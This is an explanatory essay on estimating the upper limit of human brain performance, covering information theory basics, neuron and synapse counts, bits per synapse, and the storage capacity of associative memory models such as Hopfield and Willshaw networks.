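# Estimating the upper limit of human brain performance: information capacity and the need for a definition of intelligence

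## What a limit on the brain would be a limit on

The upper limit of human brain performance is the most that a human brain could store, transmit or accomplish, given its physical make-up. Attempts to calculate it go back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann, who put the brain's memory at 10^20 bits in *The Computer and the Brain*. Foresight Update's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988) lists his figure among several based on the brain's "hardware". A brain has a finite number of cells and connections, and noise limits how finely each connection can vary, so the brain should hold a finite amount of information. But the published estimates differ by dozens of powers of ten. They often measure different things, and none of them is by itself a limit on how intelligent a person could be.

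### Neurons, synapses and bits

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, when those signals add up to enough, sends a brief electrical pulse along a fibre. The pulse arrives at synapses, the junctions between neurons. At most synapses, it triggers the release of a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to send a pulse of its own. Synapses differ in strength, which is how much they affect the receiving neuron. Activity can change these strengths for a long time and can also add or remove synapses. Most neuroscientists regard these lasting changes, called synaptic plasticity, as a main basis of learning.

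Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes the chemical exchanges between neurons as statistically noisy, meaning that the same pulse does not always have the same effect. This noise limits how much information a synapse can hold. If two synaptic strengths differ by less than the noise, the rest of the brain cannot distinguish them, so they count as one.

The unit for such counts is the bit, the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities holds. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), the paper that founded information theory, begins with devices that have two stable positions, such as an electrical relay, which stores one bit. N relays have 2^N possible states and store N bits, the base-2 logarithm of 2^N. Using the logarithm makes capacities add as people expect, so two punched cards hold twice as much information as one,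 even though the number of possible states is squared.

When the possibilities are not equally likely, the measure is entropy, the average number of bits needed to say which of them occurred:

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + … + pₙ log₂(1/pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81 bits, since its result is partly predictable. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, suggest thinking of entropy as the average number of yes/no questions it takes to find out the result. One of Shannon's examples makes this exact. A source emits the letter A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. Someone who asks "Is it A?", then "Is it B?", then "Is it C?", and stops as soon as the answer is settled, needs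 1.75 questions on average, and the formula also gives 1.75 bits.

Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It equals the entropy of one quantity minus the entropy that remains once the other is known. Timme and Lapish imagine two linked coins, each fair on its own, that land the same way 80% of the time. Seeing one coin cuts the uncertainty about the other from 1 bit to 0.72, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. In a brain, the two quantities might be the strength of a synapse and some past experience.

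Errors can reduce the information a line delivers by more than the share of digits they corrupt, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. In Shannon's example, a line carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and noise flips one in a hundred. The line then delivers 919 bits a second rather than 990. If noise flips half the digits, the line delivers no information, even though the other half still arrive correct by chance.

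Neither entropy nor mutual information measures usefulness. Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem. Similarly, Timme and Lapish point out that finding that two neurons share 0.05 bits of mutual information does not even show whether one excites or inhibits the other.

### Amounts, rates and operations

Storage is measured in bits, or in bytes of eight bits each, and rates are measured in bits per second. The rate that comes up most often in this subject is throughput, the rate at which a person takes in or acts on information relevant to a task. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates human throughput at about 10 bits per second, while about 10^9 bits per second arrive through the senses. A brain with low throughput can still have a large store, but filling it takes a long time. At 10 bits per second, one gigabyte takes about 25 years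 without a break.

An operation is a step of processing, and authors differ on what counts as a step. *Brain limits*, which bases its estimate on the brain's power use, counts each jump of a nerve impulse along a millimetre of fibre. Each jump uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules, so a brain running on 10 watts can manage at most 2 × 10^15 jumps a second. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10^15 bytes for the brain's storage and cites 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second for its processing, but warns that the literature uses "operations" loosely. The figure 10^15 appears in both sources by coincidence, so one number cannot be used to check the other.

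Figures also differ in how they relate to the true value. An upper bound is a number that the true value cannot exceed, so it can be correct and still be far too high. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein showed that a region of limited size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information. "It's a very big bound, but it's a finite bound," he told Freiberger (2014), in *The limits of information*. The encyclopedia article *Bekenstein bound* calculates it as 2.6 × 10^42 bits for an average brain. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites a tighter limit by the physicist Seth Lloyd, about 10^31 bits for one kilogram of matter in one litre, which is close to the brain's mass and volume. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) gives a looser one, 8 × 10^67 bits for a surface the size of the brain's. These limits are consistent, since anything below 10^31 is also below 10^42 and 10^67. But the loosest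 is about 53 orders of magnitude above the number of synapses, and *Does a label survive the loop?* rightly concludes that a bound this remote cannot decide anything.

An estimate of the brain's limit, such as von Neumann's, may be too high or too low. A person's actual performance shows only that the limit is at least that high, so even the best results so far in memory or chess don't establish an upper limit on what brains can do.

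### The finite-settings argument

We need two more terms to connect bits with how well a brain performs. A policy is a complete rule for what an agent does after any history of inputs. A score is any rule that assigns a number to a policy's performance, so that one can rank policies. The argument for an upper limit is as follows.

1. A brain has finitely many distinguishable settings.
2. If its adjustable state comes to B bits, it has at most 2^B settings.
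3. Each setting fixes one policy.
4. A score gives each policy a number, and any finite set of numbers has a largest member.
5. So at least one of the policies open to the brain scores as high as any of them can. That score is the ceiling.

**Finitely many settings** is the premise that people have disputed most. If a synapse's strength could take any value on a continuous scale, and the brain could use every decimal place, one synapse would hold unlimited information. Lokhorst (2000), in *Why I Am Not a Super Turing Machine*, gives two reasons to think otherwise. The first is the Bekenstein bound, from which he infers that a human body has room only for a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite number of states. He grants that the bound comes from black-hole physics and that physicists have no complete theory of quantum gravity, but replies that the derivation had withstood twenty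 years of scrutiny. The second reason is noise, which seems the better one because it needs no exotic physics. Wolfgang Maass and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1999 that neural networks with continuous values, when subject to common kinds of noise, are in general no more powerful than finite automata that make random errors. Real neurons may work differently from the networks in the proof, but they are very unlikely to be able to recover the hundredth decimal place of a synapse's strength from a noisy chemical signal.

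The logician Kurt Gödel objected that Alan Turing treated the mind as static, as Sieg (2006) recounts in *On mind & Turing's machines*. Gödel thought that a mind keeps developing, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow towards infinity as it works. Yet he also took the brain to be, to all appearances, a finite machine made of neurons and their connections. He held both views by denying that the working of the mind reduces to that of the brain, a conclusion that also relied on his conviction that no number-theoretic problem is beyond the human mind. His objection therefore doesn't challenge the premise that the brain is finite. It is also doubtful that he was describing any one person, since Sieg notes that by "human mind" he meant something more general than an individual's mind.

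Shannon's relay count again gives a limit of at most 2^B, where B is the structural capacity, the number of bits needed to specify the brain's adjustable parts, whether or not the brain can use them as memory. The actual number could be lower because growth and learning may never lead to some settings of those parts, and many other settings may produce identical behaviour.

**Each setting gives one policy.** Russell and Subramanian worked out this step for computers in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A given machine can run only a finite set of programs, and each program determines what the machine does after every possible sequence of inputs. A brain, unlike a stored program, rewrites itself as it goes. The step still holds if "setting" means the brain's whole adjustable state at the start, because the policy then already covers everything the brain would learn from each possible course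 of experience. It also holds if the brain has random noise, because the policy then gives probabilities of actions and the score is an average. But people differ in their genes and in the layout of their brains, so B has to include the bits that describe those differences. Otherwise, the ceiling holds for only one person.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, reached a similar result in 1967, in a passage that Lokhorst quotes. He wrote that one could in principle build a finite machine that behaved exactly like a particular man throughout his life, by giving it the proper response to every sequence of stimuli he might ever receive.

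If an agent has finitely many policies, at least one of them must have the highest score. An agent with infinitely many policies might have no best one, because its scores could follow a sequence such as 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, which has no largest member. Russell and Subramanian treat the score as external to both the agent and its environment, as a definition of the problem the designer wants solved. Where there are several possible environments, they average the scores, weighting each environment by its probability.

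The argument looks sound, at least for anyone who accepts that people think with their brains, but the same five steps also prove that a pocket calculator and an earthworm have ceilings. Russell and Subramanian consider a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, playing chess under tournament rules against human grandmasters. Eight megabytes is 2^26 bits, about 67 million, so the memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with some twenty million digits. One or more of them must have the best expected result. Russell and Subramanian say they are not yet ready to identify which, and the argument does not show how many points the best program would win.

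Shannon proved that some code can carry messages over a noisy channel at any rate below the channel's capacity with as few errors as one likes. He did this without constructing the code, by averaging the errors over a large class of codes and observing that at least one must do as well as the average. So he too left the best method unidentified, but he could still give the limit. The capacity of a channel is defined by a measure of performance, the bits per second received almost without error, whereas the structural capacity of a brain includes no such measure.

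### A device with two bits

A device simple enough to check by hand shows how much depends on the score. It repeatedly receives a random 0 or 1 and answers with a 0 or 1. It has two one-bit settings, one for its answer when the input is 0 and one for its answer when the input is 1. The device therefore has four possible policies: always answer 0, always answer 1, copy the input, or invert it.

The device's score is the share of its answers that are correct. The correct answer on each trial is either a copy of the input or its opposite, chosen at random beforehand, and the device gets no hint which.

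| Policy | Every trial is copying | Copying and inverting equally often | Copying three times as often as inverting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Copy | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Invert | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Ceiling** | **1.0** | **0.5** | **0.75** |

The capacity is two bits in every column. The ceiling changes from 1.0 to 0.5 to 0.75 only because the score changes. In the middle column, all four policies tie, so none is best.

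More capacity would not help. Two bits already cover every possible rule from one binary digit to another, and a device with a million more could remember every past trial and still be right half the time in the middle column, because past trials do not help predict the next one. A second input that indicates whether the trial is copying or inverting would help. Four one-bit settings, one for each combination of the two inputs, are then enough for a device to copy or invert as required and score 1.0 in all three columns.

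## From neurons and connections to a number of bits

No one can list all the settings of a brain, as they could for a two-bit device, so researchers estimate its structural capacity by multiplying the number of synapses by the number of bits each synapse can hold. They usually derive the number of synapses from a count of neurons. Some also add the bits needed to specify which neurons connect to which.

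### Neurons

Textbooks long said the human brain had 100 billion neurons. According to Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, published estimates went from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981 before settling at 100 billion around 1991, and no study seems to be the source of that last figure. In BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel recalls that she asked prominent colleagues who had counted the neurons.

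Her group published a count in 2009, in a paper led by Frederico Azevedo. Counting neurons in a few slices under a microscope and scaling up is risky because neurons are much denser in some regions than in others. The group instead used the isotropic fractionator, a method that dissolves the tissue, breaking the cells open but leaving their nuclei whole. Stirring then spreads the nuclei evenly through a liquid. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting the nuclei in a few drops and scaling to the total volume gives the number of cells. A stain for NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons, separates neurons from other cells, but Goriely notes that it misses some types of neuron that lack the protein.

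The result was 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. It came from the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. The paper gave the average and the range but not the individual counts, which Goriely reconstructed as 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. Four values are not many. Goriely calculated a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true average in 95% of repeated studies:

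86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4, or about 73 to 99 billion

where 3.18 is the standard multiplier for a sample of four.

The only other whole-brain count he found came from the group of Roberto Lent, who had helped develop the method, and used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84. Their brains had 62 to 72 billion neurons. The interval for the average was 61 to 73 billion, which barely overlaps the interval from the other count. The women's brains were lighter, and scaling their average up by weight would bring it to 79 billion. But the two lightest of the five brains had the most neurons, so the scaling is hard to justify. Age and sex don't clearly explain the gap either.

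Lent (2025) replied in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defending the figure and stressing how hard it is to work with human brains after death, but he also recommended caution in using such estimates. Goriely's statistical argument is stronger, since nine brains from two studies that disagree cannot fix an average to within a few billion. However, the dispute matters little for estimating the brain's capacity, because even the widest range Goriely allows, 61 to 99 billion neurons, spans a factor of only 1.6.

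The location of the neurons matters more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that about 16 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) compiles figures of 69 billion for the cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, and less than 1 billion for the deeper regions and the brainstem. The cortical figure is uncertain. Three studies found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in all three some people had about twice as many cortical neurons as others.

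### Synapses

Researchers estimate the number of synapses in a human brain by counting those in small samples of cortex and scaling up. They have mapped every neuron and synapse only in much smaller brains, such as a fruit fly's, which has 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, according to Scientific American.

Studies of this kind give about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the cerebral cortex, with an average of 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10^14 synapses in total. *Scale of the Human Brain* (AI Impacts, 2015) extends this figure to the whole brain using the neocortex's share of the brain's volume, about 80%, and of its energy use, about 44%. If the number of synapses is proportional to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex. If it is proportional to energy use, the whole brain has about 2.3 times as many. The resulting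 range is 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses. Neither measure is a very good guide, but both would have to be badly wrong for the total to fall far outside that range.

A newer and much more detailed sample supports the cortical figure. In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (2024), Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues reconstructed 1.05 cubic millimetres of temporal cortex that surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The team cut the sample into 5,019 slices, photographed them with an electron microscope and trained software to find the synapses. The software found 149.9 million. Hand-checking showed that it missed 11% of excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and 35% of inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. About 3% of its detections were false. The corrected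 total was 152.8 million.

That is about 146 million per cubic millimetre. AI Impacts quotes a neocortical volume of about a million cubic millimetres, which gives 1.5 × 10^14 synapses, very close to the older figure. The agreement is partly luck. The product is probably too high, because the volume includes white matter, the fibres under the cortex, which contains few synapses. The sample also came from one region of one patient, and Shapson-Coe and colleagues could not rule out subtle effects of long-term epilepsy or its treatment. The sample contained about 57,000 cells, at most a third of them neurons, so there were at least 8,000 synapses per neuron, which is reasonably close to 7,000.

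Many published totals are several times higher, often because of a mistake that AI Impacts traced. The figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron applies to the 20 billion neurons of the neocortex. In 2015, AI Impacts found that Wikipedia had applied it to 100 billion neurons, which gives 7 × 10^14 synapses. With the newer count of 86 billion neurons, the same mistake gives 6 × 10^14.

Most of those 86 billion neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which receive only a handful of inputs each. At five inputs each, 69 billion granule cells would account for 3.5 × 10^11 synapses, less than 1% of the cortical total. Assuming 7,000 each would instead give 4.8 × 10^14. Granule cells send signals to Purkinje cells, which can have up to 200,000 synapses each, but there are only tens of millions of Purkinje cells. They add a few times 10^12 synapses, which is still small compared with the cortical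 total.

Knight (2025) makes this mistake in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*. He correctly reports that 69 billion neurons are in the cerebellum and that the figure of 7,000 synapses comes from cortical pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, but he still uses 7,000 as the average for all 86 billion neurons.

### How finely a synapse can be set

The number of bits a synapse can hold depends on the range of strengths it can have and how precisely the brain sets them. The range is fairly easy to measure, but precision is harder, because a difference in strength between two synapses may reflect their different histories rather than imprecision.

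Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a way around this. A neuron sends signals along its axon and receives them on branches called dendrites. Occasionally one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same pulses and shared the same dendritic activity, so they should be equally strong if the mechanism that sets their strength is perfectly precise. Any difference in strength between them shows how imprecise the mechanism is.

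The team looked for such pairs in electron microscope images of the adult rat hippocampus, a region important for forming new memories. Most excitatory synapses there sit on spines, small knobs on the dendrite. The team could not measure a synapse's strength directly in dead tissue, so they used the volume of the spine's head, which correlates strongly with it. In 17 pairs, ten from one rat and seven from two others, the two heads were nearly the same size. Spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites were no more alike than spines picked at random. This makes it unlikely that the axon alone sets the size.

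Precision is measured by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a set of values divided by their mean. The median for these pairs was 0.083, and small synapses were no less precise than large ones. The largest spine was 60 times the size of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated that 26 different sizes could fit in this range if an ideal observer had to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. This corresponds to log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. The 69% threshold is a convention from experiments on perception, and a threshold of 76% would give 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

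Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the data from one of the rats with a method that does not need this convention.

1. They took the ten pairs and found a median coefficient of variation of 0.12. The rise from 0.083 seems to come mostly from the formula. For two values, the version of the standard deviation they used is √2 times larger, and 0.083 × √2 is 0.117. A coefficient of 0.12 means that the two spines in a typical pair differ by about 17% of their average volume.
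2. They sorted all 288 complete spines in the sample by volume. Starting with the smallest, they put spines into one bin until the next spine differed from the smallest by more than a coefficient of 0.12. That spine started a new bin, and so on. This produced 24 bins.
3. They treated the share of spines in each bin as a probability and calculated the entropy, which was 4.1 bits.
4. If all 24 bins had been equally full, the entropy would have been log₂ 24, or 4.59 bits, the most that 24 sizes allow.

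The 288 spines were far from evenly distributed across the 24 size bins, and the fullest bin held 36 of them. The distribution had the same entropy as about 17 equally common sizes. Samavat and colleagues call 4.1 bits a lower bound on the capacity and 4.59 bits an upper bound, but only for these synapses and this way of measuring strength.

The new method is less sensitive to outliers than the 2015 method. Adding a single very large spine from an earlier study raised the new method's count of size bins from 24 to 25, whereas the 2015 method's count would have jumped to 39. But the new count also depends on how many spines are in the sample. The largest of the 288 spines was 163 times the size of the smallest, and about 30 bins would fit edge to edge in that range. The count was only 24 because parts of the range contained no spines, and a larger sample might fill some of those gaps.

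The estimate of 24 sizes comes from ten pairs and 288 spines in one layer of one part of one rat's hippocampus, and its standard error is 5.4. It covers only synapses on spines, while about a third of the synapses in the human cortical sample were inhibitory, and inhibitory synapses are mostly elsewhere on the neuron. Extending the result to the whole human brain is therefore a guess. The guess is tolerable because the maximum number of bits is the logarithm of the number of sizes. An error of 5.4 sizes in either direction keeps the maximum between 4.2 and 4.9 bits, and doubling the number of sizes would add only one bit.

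The figure may be too low, because errors in measuring the spines make the pairs look less alike than they are, and because synapses may also store information in their chemistry without changing size. But it may also be too high. Each bin is about as wide as the difference within a typical pair, so the two members of a pair must often fall in neighbouring bins. A synapse's bin therefore does not depend on its history alone, and the mutual information between bin and history must be less than 4.1 bits.

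A bigger doubt is whether synapses use this fine scale at all. Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues reported in 2022 that synapses between pyramidal cells in one layer of the mouse visual cortex fall into a smaller and a larger group, with continuous variation inside each. Two synapses joining the same two cells tended to be in the same group, but their sizes within the group were unrelated. If shared activity determines only the group, the size of such a synapse holds at most about one bit of information about that activity, and the finer differences are noise. The rat data may also contain two groups, with a second peak around the 21st bin. Samavat and colleagues note that this would be compatible with 24 distinguishable sizes, since a synapse could belong to one of two groups and still have a precise size within it. The close match within their pairs suggests that synapses in the hippocampus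 do have such precise sizes. It is not clear which case is more typical of the human brain.

Even when a synapse's strength is precise, the brain cannot read it from one pulse, because most synapses often fail to release any transmitter. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many pulses it would take to average out this source of noise alone to a coefficient of variation of 0.083. A synapse that releases transmitter half the time needs 145 pulses, or about 2.4 minutes at one pulse per second. One that releases it a tenth of the time needs 1,306 pulses, or about 22 minutes. The researchers propose that the slow chemistry of the spine does this averaging when it sets the spine's size.

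### Bits in the wiring

Brains also form and remove synapses, so the pattern of connections between neurons can store information too. Nowinski calculates that it takes 36.3 bits to identify one neuron out of 86 billion, so if a synapse could connect to any neuron, its location would seem to hold about eight times as much information as its strength. If it could connect only to one of a million neighbours, its location would hold 20 bits.

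*Cellular computation and cognition* describes an extreme case, a table with a row and a column for each of 10^10 cortical neurons. Each of its 10^20 entries records whether one neuron connects to another, which suggests a capacity of 10^20 bits. The article calls the table an absurd way to store connections and says that many of the possible connections are probably unreachable. In addition, an entry holds a full bit only if a connection is as likely as not. With 10^14 synapses, only one entry in a million records a connection, so the entropy of the whole table falls to about 2 × 10^15 bits, or 21 bits per synapse.

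Real neurons have far less choice, because a new spine can only reach an axon that already passes close by. Stepanyants, Hof and Chklovskii (2002), in *Geometry and Structural Plasticity of Synaptic Connectivity*, call every place where a spine could reach an axon a potential synapse, whether or not a synapse exists there. In their example, a dendrite with three synapses and only three potential ones has a single possible pattern. With four potential synapses there are 4 patterns, and with ten there are 120. Choosing three out of ten therefore gives log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits, about 2.3 bits per synapse. Naming the three partners one after another would take 10 bits, but that counts the same pattern six times, once for each order of listing them.

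To estimate the number of potential synapses in real tissue, they imagined a cylinder around each dendrite with a radius equal to the length of a spine. Any axon that crosses the cylinder is within reach. The share of potential synapses that actually exist, which they call the filling fraction, is then

f = 2 / (π × s × L × b × n)

where s is the length of a spine, L the total length of a neuron's dendrites, b the average distance between synaptic sites along an axon, and n the number of neurons per unit of volume. In the mouse cortex, s is 2 micrometres, L is 3,500 micrometres, b is 4.5 micrometres and n is 7.8 × 10^-5 per cubic micrometre, so f is 0.26. About three out of four potential synapses are empty. The formula assumes that axons run past dendrites at random, neither seeking them out nor avoiding them.

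Each potential synapse is then like a biased coin that comes up "connected" 26% of the time, which has an entropy of 0.83 bits. Since only 26% of potential synapses exist, this is 0.83/0.26, or 3.2 bits per actual synapse. *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* uses a filling fraction of 0.2 for a block of cortex with 100,000 neurons, which gives 3.6 bits per actual synapse by the same calculation.

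So the wiring within reach of a spine holds about as much information as the connection strengths do, and only about a tenth of the 36 bits needed to identify any neuron. Axons and dendrites can also grow new branches that bring more partners within reach, but this usually takes days, and it is uncertain how much of it happens in adults. The 3.2-bit estimate also depends on every pattern of connections being possible and on the brain being able to tell them all apart. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* notes that only an ideal observer with direct access to each synapse's strength and location could reach limits of this kind. Such limits don't measure how much a network can store and read back through its own activity.

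### The total

The simplest estimate multiplies 10^14 synapses by 4.6 bits each, which gives 4.6 × 10^14 bits, or about 58 terabytes. Knight uses 86 billion neurons, 7,000 synapses per neuron and 4.7 bits per synapse, and gets 2.8 × 10^15 bits. Other inputs from the literature give higher and lower totals.

| Synapses | Bits per synapse | Total bits | Terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 1 (two sizes only) | 1 × 10^14 | 13 |
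| 10^14 | 4.6 (strength) | 4.6 × 10^14 | 58 |
| 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 (AI Impacts) | 4.6 (strength) | 0.8 to 1.5 × 10^15 | 104 to 184 |
| 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 (AI Impacts) | 7.8 (strength and nearby wiring) | 1.4 to 2.5 × 10^15 | 176 to 312 |
| 6 × 10^14 (Knight) | 4.7 (strength) | 2.8 × 10^15 | 354 |
| 10^15 | 4.6 (strength) | 4.6 × 10^15 | 575 |

Most of the spread in the totals comes from the number of synapses. Knight's total is 6.2 times the simplest one, and his synapse count accounts for a factor of 6.0. The dispute over the figure of 86 billion neurons has little effect, because the better synapse counts come from the cortex and do not use the whole-brain figure. Uncertainty about bits per synapse matters only if synapses have just two useful sizes, which would cut the total by a factor of 4.6.

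The third and fourth rows seem the most defensible because they use a whole-brain count without the granule-cell mistake. They put the structural capacity at roughly 10^15 bits, to within a factor of about three, provided that human synapses resemble the rat's. This estimate is not a strict upper bound because it leaves out any storage in the cells' chemistry and in new axon branches.

Agreement between published totals can be misleading. Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, also arrive at 10^15 bits. They assume 10^11 neurons with 10^4 synapses each, or 10^15 synapses, which is several times more than the cortical counts support. They count 5 to 10 bits per synapse for strength and wiring together, then divide by ten to allow for redundancy (storing the same thing more than once for safety). The high synapse count and the large allowance for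 redundancy roughly cancel.

Knight uses his total to argue that the brain cannot be a digital computer. He estimates that a lifetime of distinguishable sensations comes to 9.5 × 10^15 bits, 3.4 times what he thinks the brain can hold. Correcting his synapse count would widen this gap, so the mistake does not help his case. The weak step is his inference that the brain must hold everything a person has experienced because present experience depends on all of it. Something can depend on all its past inputs without storing each one, as a running total does in only a few digits.

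Estimates in petabytes often refer to the size of a computer file that describes the brain, not to the brain's own capacity. Shapson-Coe and colleagues' images of one cubic millimetre of brain tissue take up 1.4 petabytes, while the strengths of the synapses in it, at 4.6 bits each, would fit into less than 100 megabytes. Nowinski calculates that a map of all the brain's connections would need between 0.14 and 95 petabytes, depending on the number of synapses and the level of detail. His basic format uses 14 bytes, or 112 bits, for each synapse, mostly to identify the two neurons it joins. A brain does not have to store those identifiers, because the synapse physically connects the two neurons.

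### Counting firing patterns

A few authors count every possible pattern of brain activity, and their numbers are vastly larger. Borresen and O'Brien (2019), in *An Upper Bound on the Number of Discrete States Possible*, consider a theory that the brain represents information through the groups of neurons that fire together. Three neurons can be grouped in five ways: all together, any one apart from the other two, or each on its own. Borresen and O'Brien calculate the number of groupings for the whole brain, then count the orders in which the groups could fire. Their result is 10 to a power that itself has about 95 trillion digits.

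They say that this is a theoretical limit and that they are not asking how many states a real brain can be in. Even so, the number cannot be compared directly with 10^15 bits, because it counts states, and the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of that count. Like Shannon's relays, 86 billion neurons that are each either on or off hold only 86 billion bits, or about 11 gigabytes.

The calculation also contains two mistakes. It assumes 8.6 × 10^12 neurons, a hundred times too many. More seriously, it counts firing orders by arranging all the possible groupings of neurons in sequence, when it should arrange the groups within each grouping. Three neurons, for example, have five possible groupings. Four of these contain one or two groups and so have only one repeating order each, while the fifth, with all three neurons separate, has two. That makes six patterns, but the formula gives 34.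 The correct count for 86 billion neurons gives about 3 × 10^12 bits, less than a hundredth of what 10^14 synapses hold at 4.6 bits each.

Collins and Jin distinguish the brain's activity state, the pattern of firing at a given moment, from its storage state, the connections and their strengths. A firing pattern is gone within moments unless it changes some synapses. Counting over longer stretches of time can make the number of possible patterns as large as one likes, but it doesn't increase how much the brain can remember.

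## How much a learning rule can store and read back

A synapse with 24 distinguishable sizes might hold 4.6 bits, but only an ideal observer could read them all. A neuron receives only the combined signal of thousands of synapses, and each synapse has usually changed in response to many experiences. Retrievable capacity therefore includes only information that a learning rule can write into the synapses and a later signal can recover while other memories share them.

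Collins and Jin give an example from the physicist John Hopfield's 2006 model. Each memory describes a person by 50 properties with 20 possible values each, or 50 × log₂ 20 ≈ 216 bits. The network has 1,000 neurons and just under a million two-state synapses, enough for about 4,500 such memories if every bit were usable. In Hopfield's simulations, recall became noticeably worse at about 250 memories, because memories that share active neurons also share synapses and interfere with one another.

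### Learning a fixed set of memories

In 1969, David Willshaw and colleagues described one of the simplest memory networks, which links patterns in one group of neurons to patterns in another through synapses that are either on or off. *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* puts the network's capacity at 0.69 bits per synapse.

1. All synapses start off. To store a pair of patterns with k active neurons each, the rule switches on every synapse from an active input neuron to an active output neuron. Synapses that are already on stay on.
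2. To recall a memory, the k input neurons fire again. An output neuron fires if all k of its synapses from them are on.
3. If a share p of all synapses is on, a neuron outside the pattern fires by mistake with probability p^k. This gives about one mistake per recall when k = log₂ n / log₂(1/p).
4. Each memory uses k² of the n² synapses, so the network reaches the share p after about (n²/k²) × ln(1/(1 − p)) memories.
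5. An output pattern holds about k × log₂ n bits. Multiplying by the number of memories and dividing by n² gives log₂(1/p) × ln(1/(1 − p)) bits per synapse. The maximum is at p = 1/2, where it equals ln 2, or 0.69.

With 1,000 neurons, each memory activates k = 10 of them, and the network can store about 6,900 memories. Each memory holds 78 bits, so the network stores 0.54 bits per synapse even before subtracting for mistakes. It approaches 0.69 only when it is very large, its patterns have very few active neurons and the input at recall has no errors. *Competitive learning to generate sparse representations for associative memory* (2023) adds that the patterns must use all neurons about equally often. The calculation also assumes that every input neuron connects to every output neuron, whereas only about 10% of neighbouring pairs of neurons in the cortex are connected.

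Hopfield's original 1982 network has N neurons, all connected to each other. Each memory is a random pattern in which about half the neurons are active. For each memory, the learning rule adds 1 to the strength of a connection if its two neurons are in the same state and subtracts 1 otherwise. Given part of a pattern, the neurons switch on and off until they settle into the full pattern. According to *An attractor neural network architecture with an ultra high information capacity* (2015), this works for up to 0.138N patterns. Each pattern holds N bits and there are about N² connections, so the capacity is 0.138 bits per connection if recall is perfect. Each pair of neurons has two connections, one in each direction, which always have the same strength. Counting them as one would double the figure to 0.28.

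The number of distinguishable synaptic strengths can be a very misleading measure of how much a network stores. In a Hopfield network of 1,000 neurons that has stored 138 memories, each strength is the sum of 138 terms of +1 or −1. The entropy of such a sum is 4.6 bits, which happens to equal the upper figure for the rat synapses. But all the strengths come from the same 138 patterns of 1,000 bits each, so the million synapses together can hold at most 138,000 bits. Most of the information in each synapse is also in others. Samavat and colleagues' method analyzes the sizes of synapses one by one, so it could not detect this repetition.

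Willshaw's and Hopfield's figures each describe one learning rule. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner worked out the most that any choice of synaptic strengths could store. She considered a single unit that adds up N inputs, each multiplied by the strength of its synapse, and fires if the sum is positive. The unit has to give the right answer, fire or not, to P random input patterns. *Neural networks* (2023) explains that she calculated the volume of all the combinations of strengths that get every answer right. This volume shrinks as P grows and reaches zero at P = 2N. Each answer is one bit, so a continuous synapse can store at most 2 bits in this task, even though an ideal observer could read unlimited information from it. In a network of N such units, each reproducing its own part of every pattern, the limit is 2N patterns, 14 times what Hopfield's rule achieves.

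For synapses with only two strengths, Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard calculated a limit of about 0.83 bits in 1989. The limit has to be below 1 because N such synapses have 2^N possible settings, and each random requirement rules out half of them on average, leaving about one setting after N requirements. Mathematicians have proved Gardner's figure of 2. *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) and *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) each supply half of a proof of the 0.83 figure, but the proof still depends on a condition about an explicit function.

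A synapse with 24 sizes can store at least as much as a two-state synapse, since it could be restricted to its smallest and largest sizes, and no more than a continuous one. Its capacity in Gardner's task is therefore between 0.83 and 2 bits, well short of 4.6 bits.

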